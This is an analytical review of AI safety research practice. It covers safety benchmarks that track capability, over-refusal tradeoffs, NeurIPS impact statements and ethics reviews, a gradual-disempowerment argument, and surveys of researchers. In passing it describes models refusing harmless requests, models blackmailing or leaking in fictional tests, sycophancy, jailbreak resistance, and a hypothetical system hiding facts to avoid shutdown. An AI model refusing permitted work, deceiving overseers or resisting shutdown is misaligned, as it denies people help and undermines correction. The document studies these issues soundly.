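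They collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order. With four models, swapping the top two in one of two otherwise identical rankings gives a correlation of 0.8.

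| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | People choose its answers over another model's | 0.62 |
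| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves less harmfully in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, including both of those that measured human preferences. This is awkward for preference training. People prefer answers from a model that knows more, so a company can raise its "alignment" score just by building a more capable model.

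The choice of formula for calibration can make a large difference. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while RMS calibration error, another measure, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to calibration error, p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. For perfectly calibrated models, this term is about 0.21 if the model is right 70% of the time and about 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores better even though both are equally well calibrated.

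A safety result can still have value when the correlation is high, because Ren and colleagues compared different models, while a safety experiment usually compares one model before and after a change. They accept that the Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model. Similarly, InstructGPT started from GPT-3 and gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often, a difference that greater size or more pretraining could not explain.

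The correlation may also have a common cause, because companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also afford more safety work. Benefits that come with capability still matter, since a patient is better off with a true answer whatever made the model more truthful. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with where researchers should put their effort. They say researchers could do more good by working on properties that will not improve anyway as models grow.

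A low correlation with capability proves little by itself, as Ren and colleagues also say, because a useless benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero. But they doubt that telling people to use benchmarks carefully will be enough. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that give the model all the information it needs to answer. Its designers included these only for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

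### Later tests of the correlation

Newer evidence supports the assumption that one number can summarise much of a model's capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation.

Safety is harder to summarise. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to each other, though the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

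One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score is the same either way. Desai and colleagues found that this score was more closely related to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. Companies often report no other bias result when they release a model.

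These correlations can depend heavily on which models researchers include. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Recognising harmless behaviour appeared to trade off against refusing harmful tasks across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but not across 18 (0.02). They also compared scores on two knowledge tests with how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, but they could not tell from the data whether the relationship had really changed. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so their exact figures deserve similar caution.

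Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers could have similar knowledge scores but quite different safety scores. This suggests that safety depends on more than capability, though they did not test which of the developers' decisions caused the difference.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse requests it should answer. OpenAI had noticed this problem in ChatGPT, where more cautious training made the model decline questions it could answer correctly. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same tradeoff among 134 models. It also found that eight safety benchmarks measured three distinct abilities, and that how strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to the ability measured by TruthfulQA.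 A company that reports only how often its model refuses harmful requests can therefore make the model look safer by training it to refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

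## What happened when conferences made room for warnings by rule

Researchers in the earlier cases chose to write about harm, and then had to convince reviewers that their papers were good research. In March 2018, a group from the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, proposed that reviewers ask every author what harm the work might do.

### A small change to peer review

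In *It's Time to Do Something*, a later copy of that proposal, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists routinely described how their work would benefit society but almost never how it might cause harm. They compared them to doctors who write about a treatment's benefits and ignore its side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant applications cover both, with evidence. To begin with, authors would have to address any relevant harm that had attracted significant press coverage. For example, someone who invents a device that helps disabled people do a task alone would also discuss the assistants who might lose their jobs and the users who might miss their company.

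Hecht and colleagues wanted researchers whose work could do harm to suggest policies or technologies that would limit the damage, and wanted conferences to publish the work even if its likely effect was still bad. But they thought universities should hold it against researchers if they kept choosing such projects, as they would with plagiarism. They wanted grant reviewers to be stricter than conferences, because taxpayers should not have to pay for research that hurts them.

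Hecht and colleagues argued that researchers already predict benefits whenever they apply for grants, in reply to the objection that nobody can foresee how people will use an invention. They also expected some authors to reuse a boilerplate statement for many papers, but thought even this would be better than silence.

The proposal to require a discussion of harms appealed to rigour, which reviewers already valued. It treated one-sided claims as bad scholarship, so a reviewer could demand a paragraph on harm without sharing anybody's fears about a particular technology. NeurIPS introduced a similar requirement two years later and linked to the proposal in its instructions to authors. The organisers said they were responding to the field's growing influence on society, so it is unclear how much the appeal to rigour mattered.

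### What authors wrote in 2020

In 2020 every NeurIPS paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that a statement was not applicable.

The rules were unclear about whether a bad statement could get a paper rejected. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the conference told authors on one page that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned on another that it could reject papers for ethical reasons. The conference did use that power. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*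 that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average was 169 words, about seven sentences, and 10% of papers in effect declined to give one. The differences between subjects were large:

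| Main subject | Declined to give a statement | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, since an author can mention a medical use without calling it positive. Nanayakkara and colleagues saw the same tendency when they read a random sample of 300 statements. Some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any, and others added a single sentence of warning at the end.

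Nanayakkara and colleagues also sorted the effects authors discussed. Efficiency was the most common (30% of statements), followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%), privacy (19%) and generalisability (15%). Environmental harm or energy savings came up in 10%, and effects on jobs or productivity in 6%. Efficiency and generalisability are among the technical merits that Birhane and colleagues had found in most highly cited papers. Many authors therefore answered a question about social effects by repeating their method's technical merits. One statement, for example, predicted a significant broader impact from "allowing users to more accurately solve practical problems".

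None of the eleven categories was about systems that pursue the wrong goals. A likely reason appears in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 report by Critch and Krueger on how technical research might reduce the risk of human extinction. They observed that most research relevant to extinction also bears on smaller present-day problems, and that authors tend to explain their work in terms of those problems because those are more concrete. They also followed the 2018 proposal by including a section on possible bad side effects for each of the report's 29 research directions.

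### Did the authors mean it?

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) is the best-known evidence that authors treated the impact statements as a formality. Fifty researchers answered its survey, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Of those, 84% had written the statement without help from outside their team, and the vast majority had spent less than two hours on it. More than 75% thought the statements had not affected the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another expected authors to start copying from the previous year's papers.

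Others said the exercise had made them think, and some of the poor statements may have come from confusion rather than indifference. Almost 90% of those who had submitted said it was unclear how reviewers would judge a statement, and 92% of respondents wanted examples. The survey was small, anonymous, and shared through mailing lists and social media, so it may have attracted people with strong feelings either way.

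The statements also contain some evidence of effort. Three-quarters of theory papers included one, even though the conference had said that very theoretical work did not need it. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. Few teams could spare people for such work, however, and the median statement was 138 words long.

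Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that suggests why so many statements were thin. A British research funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few wrote about the environment, and none wrote about future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they felt they lacked the expertise. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. At NeurIPS, only about one in six submitting authors in the survey had consulted people outside their team or accepted help.

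The rule was also badly timed for changing research, because authors submit a paper after they have finished the work. A funder can ask about harm before a project starts. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that most statements were retrospective, partly because NeurIPS had announced the rule when many projects were well under way. Statements written at that stage might warn readers or influence the next project, but nobody has measured whether they did.

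### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and replaced it with a compulsory checklist on reproducibility, research ethics, limitations and possible harm to society. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom. Authors could answer "no" to the question about harm without risking rejection for it. They could discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for this discussion, though authors could use it for more results instead.

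This change showed what authors did when they had a choice. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 32.9%. A year earlier, about 90% of papers had contained one. The search could have missed statements that used other words. The researchers read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion of social effects, but that sample is too small to rule out such discussion in as many as a fifth of the unmatched papers. Even then, the share would have fallen to just under half.

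Most of the statements in 2020 therefore probably existed because of the rule. People who still wrote one in 2021 showed little sign of having taken more care. The median statement in the main text was 113 words, shorter than the year before. Of 231 statements that Liu and colleagues read closely, 36% discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked only about harm. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2% reported having done something about it.

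Many authors also treated the harm as outside their control, blaming malicious users, biased data or careless practitioners, or writing that their paper only shared the known problems of its subfield. The last point is often true. For example, one more method for grouping data adds very little to the existing risks to privacy. But authors can say the same of nearly every paper, so a rule applied to one paper at a time will seldom produce a warning about where a whole field is going, which is the kind of warning found in many safety arguments.

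### Who gets an ethics review

NeurIPS also expanded its ethics review in 2021. It recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who commented on any paper that an ordinary reviewer had flagged, whether or not it was likely to be accepted. In the accompanying guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) asked authors to consider, for example, whether their data identified people or contained bias.

The organisers wanted the reviews to educate authors, not police them, and the results fit that aim. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that their authors dealt with an ethical problem, and in all eight cases they did. It rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds, because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

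Reviewers flagged papers haphazardly. Only eight papers had flags from more than one reviewer. That year the conference also sent 882 papers to two separate committees to see how consistent its decisions were. One committee flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers, so their agreement was above chance but low. Some reviewers flagged papers just because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers that used collections of photographs which their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The organisers found these papers late in the process by searching for the names of the collections.

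The ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two of these reviewers read the same paper, both saw a problem in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in 26%. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, compared with about half expected by chance.

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews and found that two-thirds recommended adding material, while 6% recommended removing something, such as an experiment that predicted how attractive people were. In more than half the cases, the authors replied that they would adopt at least some of the suggestions. These reviews give a favourable picture because almost all of them are of accepted papers. The ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers are not public. Authors replied to only 31% of all ethics reviews.

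Reviewers who flagged a paper could choose from seven areas of concern, including privacy, discrimination, legal compliance and inappropriate applications. The list had no option for a system that might deceive its users or escape their control. A reviewer with that worry could have chosen "inappropriate applications", for which the form gave human rights as the example. The process worked better for concerns that the AI ethics community had already described.

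In 2023 NeurIPS introduced a formal Code of Ethics. That year reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.8% of submissions, down from 4.4% the year before. The ethics chairs took the lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the evidence for this is weak. Reviewers who flagged a main-track paper in 2023 had to name a specific concern, which may have deterred some of them. In 2022 they had often left the concern blank or answered "I don't know". The counts are also uncertain. The later report gives 362 flagged main-track papers for 2022, whereas NeurIPS (2022) originally reported 419.

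### The rules in 2026

The three conferences have different rules. NeurIPS still uses the checklist, which now draws on the Code of Ethics. Under its guidelines, papers without the checklist will be rejected before review. In 2025, NeurIPS told authors that they did not need a separate section on broader impact but should still consider the subject.

ICML kept the separate impact statement, and in 2025 it told authors to use the statement to address any copyrighted material in their data. Its paper template also includes a sentence that authors can leave in place, to the effect that the work may have many consequences for society but none that needs highlighting. Hecht and colleagues had expected authors to write boilerplate, but had not expected a conference to supply it. ICLR has its own code of ethics and makes the statement optional. Authors with something to discuss can add a short section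 that doesn't count toward the page limit.

With a stock sentence available, researchers who prove a theorem about optimisation no longer have to invent a social consequence for it, so a reader can assume that anyone who replaced the sentence had something to say. But the stock sentence also makes it easy for researchers whose work does carry risks to say nothing about them.

### Tracks for position papers

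In an impact statement, a warning takes up a few lines at the end of a paper about something else. ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025 went further by opening tracks for position papers, where the warning can be the whole paper. Lipton had complained in 2017 that technical conferences seldom accepted position papers. NeurIPS and ICML both kept their tracks for 2026.

The new tracks have published varied safety arguments. Papers at ICML in 2025 argued that companies should not be the only ones to test their AI systems, that mathematical guarantees of robustness do not yet make a model secure, and that AI safety should prioritize the future of work.

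Yang and colleagues classified 191 papers from the two 2025 tracks by the kind of argument each made. They had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, read each paper three times and took the majority answer. It classed 143 papers (74.9%) as *reformist*, meaning that they mainly proposed improving something the field already does, such as a flawed benchmark. Another 33 (17.3%) were *normative* and called for a direction the field was not pursuing. Eleven described the state of the field and four made predictions.

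These labels seem fairly reliable. A person who had not seen the model's answers gave the same label to 81% of the papers. A second language model's labels matched on 85%, but its input included the first model's answers. Yang and colleagues calculate that reformist papers would still make up more than 60% if all the disputed labels counted against them.

Reviewers showed no clear preference between reformist and normative papers. NeurIPS reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10 and ICML reviewers from 1 to 5, so Yang and colleagues doubled the ICML scores. Reformist papers then averaged 6.24 and normative ones 6.29. Without the doubling, normative papers appear to do significantly better, but only because two-thirds of them were at NeurIPS, where scores ran higher. Acceptance rates were also close, at 59% for reformist papers and 64% for normative ones.

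Yang and colleagues also scored each paper from 0 to 5 for how firmly its argument rested on concrete evidence, such as a benchmark, dataset or experiment. This depth score had almost no relationship with reviewers' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.042). With 191 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.18. The two language models' depth scores matched only half the time, and random errors in a score tend to hide a real relationship. Reviewers probably had no strong preference for well-evidenced papers, but they may have had a modest one.

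### Why so few proposals for new directions?

Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons why most position papers were reformist. One is that reviewers can check a complaint about a benchmark more easily than a claim about where the field should go. Young researchers may also fear that a hiring committee will dismiss a bold proposal as speculation. The tracks' review criteria do not explain what rigour means for such a proposal. Once most visible papers are reformist, new authors will copy them.

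These explanations are plausible, but the audit did not test them. Yang and colleagues did not interview authors or compare the tracks over several years. It is also possible that most researchers have more complaints about current practice than ideas for replacing it.

The audit's main weakness is that it missed many rejected papers. A paper's record does not become public if its authors withdraw it after rejection or the organisers reject it before review. The ICML sample therefore contained 73 accepted papers and only 23 rejected ones, a ratio that does not show how selective the track was.

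Suppose, for illustration, that 100 rejected papers were missing, half normative and half reformist, and that all scored 4. Including them would raise the normative share of papers from 17% to 29%. Normative papers would then average 4.9, compared with 5.7 for reformist papers, and reviewers who had seemed indifferent would appear to prefer reform. The missing papers could also tilt the result the other way, so the nearly equal averages of 6.24 and 6.29 describe only the papers that outsiders can see.

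Yang and colleagues want the tracks to invite more papers that set a direction, and they compare the 2025 papers with a list of works that did so, including AlexNet, *Concrete Problems* and "Stochastic Parrots". But they classify most of the works on that list as descriptive or reformist, and none as normative. A shortage of normative papers is therefore little evidence of a shortage of influential ones, and Yang and colleagues accept that their labels are a weak guide to influence.

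They put more weight on whether a paper gave other researchers something new to use or dispute. The influential works usually did, with a method or a set of proposed experiments, for example, while 23% of the 2025 papers were built around criticism of an existing benchmark and only three released a dataset. This better matches what happened with adversarial examples, where a shared attack and a common score made follow-up papers easy to write. However, Yang and colleagues chose the influential works knowing they had succeeded. Many forgotten papers also offered a new benchmark or a programme of experiments, and without counting those, nobody can say how much such contributions improve a paper's chances.

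Yang and colleagues partly agree with the objection that criticism has to come first because a field must see what is wrong with its methods before it will adopt new ones. But they doubt that new directions will follow unless the conferences ask for them. They also recommend that every position paper include a sentence about what evidence would undermine its claim, which only one of the 191 papers did. Such a sentence would be especially useful in arguments about future AI, where readers often cannot tell what the author would accept as a counterexample.

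### Existential risk in the title

The papers ICML accepted for its 2025 position track included *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including David Krueger. Most of the misalignment arguments described earlier involve a system that deceives people or resists being switched off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any system doing either.

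Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ordinary people have influence because they can strike, quit, refuse orders or spend their money elsewhere. If AI systems take over more of the work, institutions will need people less and will have less reason to look after them. Each step may be sensible for the company or government that takes it, since one that keeps using slower and more expensive people will fall behind its rivals. The losses can also reinforce each other. For example, people with less economic power will find it harder to get laws passed that protect what they have left. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody planned it.

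A critic can accept the mechanism and still doubt that it would go so far. Voters and governments might notice the trend and act while they still have power, as they have with some earlier concentrations of wealth. The argument therefore depends on whether competition would be strong enough to keep them from acting. That question is as much about politics and economics as about machine learning, and experiments on current models would not settle it.

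This makes the paper an awkward fit for an ordinary track at a capability venue, where reviewers expect a method or a result. In the misalignment paper that ICLR published a year earlier, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had moved the loss of human control out of their abstract and added a note defending their lack of experiments. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, put existential risk in their title. A track that invites arguments probably made this easier. But ICML's main-track reviewers never had to judge the paper, and position-track reviewers can recommend a paper because it deserves debate, even if they think its conclusion is wrong.

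## Which arguments persuade individual researchers

A conference can publish an argument about existential risk that few of its members believe. A small number of studies have asked members what they think. The one most relevant to how arguments are framed is a pilot study by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Collin Burns. They showed conference authors several introductions to AI safety and asked for their opinion of each.

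### Eight introductions to AI safety

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR 2021. About 28 people rated each of eight pieces, and nearly all of them read or watched all eight, which took three and a half hours by the survey's time estimates.

Five of the pieces were by people known for machine-learning research. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series "More Is Different for AI" compares an engineering approach to safety, which starts from the failures of existing systems, with a philosophical one, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced systems. An essay by Sam Bowman urges language researchers to engage with safety, one by John Schulman answers common objections, and one by Stuart Russell summarises the worry about misaligned goals. Paul Christiano's talk surveys research on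 alignment. Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, argued more directly that AI poses a serious danger. The last piece was a talk by Gates about what AI researchers think of these arguments.

Participants scored each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns reported the results as rough rankings, with ties:

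| Author | Liked | Agreed with | Informative | Place in reading order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gates | 2 | 2= | 2 | 7 |
| Bowman | 3= | 2= | 3 | 2 |
| Schulman | 3= | 2= | 4= | 8 |
| Russell | 3= | 2= | 4= | 1 |
| Christiano | 6= | not ranked | 4= | 6 |
| Cotra | 6= | 6= | 4= | 5 |
| Carlsmith | 8 | 6= | 8 | 4 |

In written comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical pieces written for a machine-learning audience, usually by someone in the field. The three lowest-ranked pieces were popular among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work. Gates and Burns therefore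 suggested writing more short technical introductions, more published papers and more lists of problems that researchers could start on immediately.

### Did they agree with the argument or with a milder one?

The pieces differed in much more than style. Participants could see who had written each one, and everyone went through the pieces in the same order. A commenter on the pilot pointed out that a newcomer might react quite differently to Carlsmith's talk, and to everything after it, if it came first instead of fourth.

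The order at the top of the ranking is also uncertain. Raters gave Steinhardt's piece an average of 5.7 for how much they liked it and Gates's 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. Another commenter calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if there were no real difference. That figure is only a rough guide, because the calculation treated the scores as coming from two separate groups even though the same people rated both pieces.

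Some readers thought the ranking mostly reflected the authors' status, and one suggested repeating the study with the names swapped. Status probably mattered, since participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, but it does not explain the whole ranking. Christiano's talk came near the bottom even though he had led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came second.

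A more serious problem is that the texts make different claims. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. A researcher could give them top marks for agreement and still think the danger Carlsmith describes is absurd. One reader remarked that an article that wasn't about AI risk at all could have won this contest.

Gates's talk is the best evidence against the view that researchers simply preferred weaker claims. It discusses alignment and existential risk at length, and Gates (2022) recommended the first 23 minutes as an introduction for people new to the arguments. But the rest of the talk reports what other machine-learning researchers said in interviews, and this audience may have enjoyed hearing that regardless of what it thought about existential risk.

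Several readers wanted Gates and Burns to ask how much each piece had changed people's minds. Another objected to the whole approach because it seemed to assume the safety arguments were correct and only needed better presentation. Many participants apparently already knew the basic case and did not accept it, so this reader thought it more useful to find out why.

### Is it honest to choose the most persuasive material?

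The pilot also started an argument about honesty. One reader suggested introducing safety with the least controversial ideas, ones that fit what a researcher already believes, and moving towards existential risk only later. The reader compared this to a propaganda technique. Another reader was alarmed and replied that the method works equally well for false conclusions, and that people should choose arguments because they are true.

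The first reader withdrew the comparison but defended the idea, arguing that nobody would be saying anything untrue and that people who doubt the danger would be welcome to use the same approach. The reader added that drawing someone's attention to a topic leaves them freer to disagree than pressing a conclusion on them. A third participant argued that strict truthfulness was too constraining if dangerous AI might arrive soon. Both of the others rejected this. The reader who had objected to propaganda added that people recruited with arguments that persuade regardless of whether they are true would be unlikely to do useful alignment research.

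Much of this disagreement is about omission. Someone who sends a colleague Steinhardt's posts is not lying, but the colleague may not learn that the sender worries about extinction. This seems acceptable if the sender will say so when asked. It is harder to defend if the sender hopes the colleague will not notice what the argument implies, and a colleague who found out might trust the next argument less.

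### Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reached similar conclusions to Gates and Burns while he was a PhD student in Tübingen. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he estimated that he had spoken to between 100 and 200 people, most of them PhD students. He spoke to some in short chats beside a poster, and to others in long discussions or talks to a group.

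Hobbhahn found people more open than he had expected. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem such as interpretability, and less likely to take him seriously when he began with extinction. They worried more about governments or criminals misusing AI than about AI misbehaving by itself. They tended to ignore blog posts but would take a paper seriously, even if it had not been peer reviewed. He had better conversations when he explained why some people were worried than when he tried to convert anyone.

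One reader asked whether Hobbhahn had really avoided alarm, since his poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes from AI more powerful than people. Hobbhahn answered that many conversations did turn to extinction, but usually after half an hour on other topics. Another reader worried about what would happen if extinction were left out. Academics often told Hobbhahn that they thought AI safety meant fairness or self-driving cars, and they might keep thinking so if nobody explained what safety researchers feared most.

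The best framing may also depend on a researcher's politics. A commenter on *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, who had discussed the subject with 30 to 50 academics, found that those on the political left responded more to arguments about bias and unemployment, and libertarians to arguments about censorship and authoritarian control. Conservatives were often surprisingly receptive to arguments about existential risk, perhaps because they tend to think of civilisation as fragile.

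Hobbhahn's account relies on recollection, and the people who stopped at his poster or came to his talks were probably more curious than their colleagues. He thought the conversations had become easier over about three years, but he had also become more senior and better at explaining, and AI had become much more capable. He could not tell how much each change had contributed. His impression that professors were the most dismissive came from only a handful of them.

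In a later review of the post, Hobbhahn reported talking less to academics and more to lawmakers, journalists and people in civil society. He said these groups were much more receptive and found it intuitively frightening that companies were building something smarter than people without knowing how to control it. That argument is far blunter than the opening he had recommended for academics. It may have worked because the audience was different or because the public had since seen ChatGPT, so its success doesn't show that his earlier advice was wrong.

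### What 97 researchers did after an interview

In February and March 2022, before the pilot, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates emailed potential participants without mentioning AI safety and paid those who took part. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates released 11 of them as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*.

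Gates asked researchers about two arguments. In the first, a company puts an AI system in charge and tells it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody can translate that instruction precisely enough into mathematics. Of the 95 respondents, 55 said at some point that this argument was valid. In the second, the system predicts that people will shut it down if they dislike its plans, so it leaves awkward facts out of its memo to them. At some point, 55 of 91 respondents called this argument valid.

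Those figures overstate acceptance, because they count anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. At least 18 people called the first argument both valid and invalid. Those who disagreed mostly had substantive reasons. They expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of development, catch it in testing, or avoid giving a system such a goal. Evidence might answer these objections, but better wording would not. People who thought human-level AI would never arrive were also less likely to accept either argument.

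In the interviews, researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index (a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written), and age made little difference. These findings did not confirm Hobbhahn's impression of senior academics.

Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said they had done something new at work because of it. No other study described here gives figures on what researchers did months after hearing the arguments.

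Accepting an argument, changing one's beliefs and changing one's work did not always go together. Researchers who had never called the first argument valid were more likely than the others to report a lasting effect on their beliefs, but less likely to report doing something new. They were not asked in which direction their beliefs had changed.

During the interviews, 13 people said they might be interested in working on alignment, usually if they could learn more or find a specific problem close to their own research. None of them later reported a new action. All 12 people who did report one had either said no to alignment research or not answered the question. If the interested group had acted as often as those who said no, about three of its members would have reported a new action. The numbers are small, so this could be chance, but it is a good reason not to use expressed interest to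 predict behaviour.

Hobbhahn had also noticed that even academics who agreed that safety was a very big problem rarely changed what they did, and that many preferred to describe their existing topic as safety research. He did not blame them, because the subject was risky for a PhD student's career. He guessed that fewer than one in ten of the lawmakers and journalists he met later meaningfully changed their actions.

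The interview results could be biased in several ways. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people invited agreed to take part, and thought those who did were unusually sociable, interested in the money or willing to help. Gates supported AI safety work and presented the case for it in person, so a polite interviewee might have sounded more persuaded than they were. Gates also tended not to ask sceptical or frustrated people whether they would work on alignment or had changed their minds. Of the 58 people with an answer on whether they had changed their minds, 24 (41%) said yes, but that share would almost certainly have been lower if Gates had asked everyone.

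### What larger surveys found

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people but collected less information about each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers given in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. Most also wanted more research on reducing the risks of AI.

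Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15%, and when it came out a commenter objected that researchers who were not worried about AI might never have opened it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that about 95% of people who began the survey finished it, and that only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Greater participation by worried researchers therefore cannot explain the main result, though people who declined for other reasons might have answered differently.

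That reply also suggests that a 5% estimate may be weak evidence of a person's convictions. People who can hardly remember thinking about a question can still give a number when asked, and the number can depend heavily on the wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a test in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5%. Asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning, they gave a median of one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

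Grace and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind among AI researchers. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and randomly assigned people to one of two wordings. Some people gave the number of years until this would have a 50% chance of being possible, and others gave the chance that it would be possible within a fixed number of years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

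Because the researchers were randomly assigned a wording, the wording must have caused most of that 17-year gap. This is unusually clear evidence that framing affects what AI researchers report. But they were answering a question rather than reading an argument, and there is no evidence that those who gave the earlier date then behaved differently.

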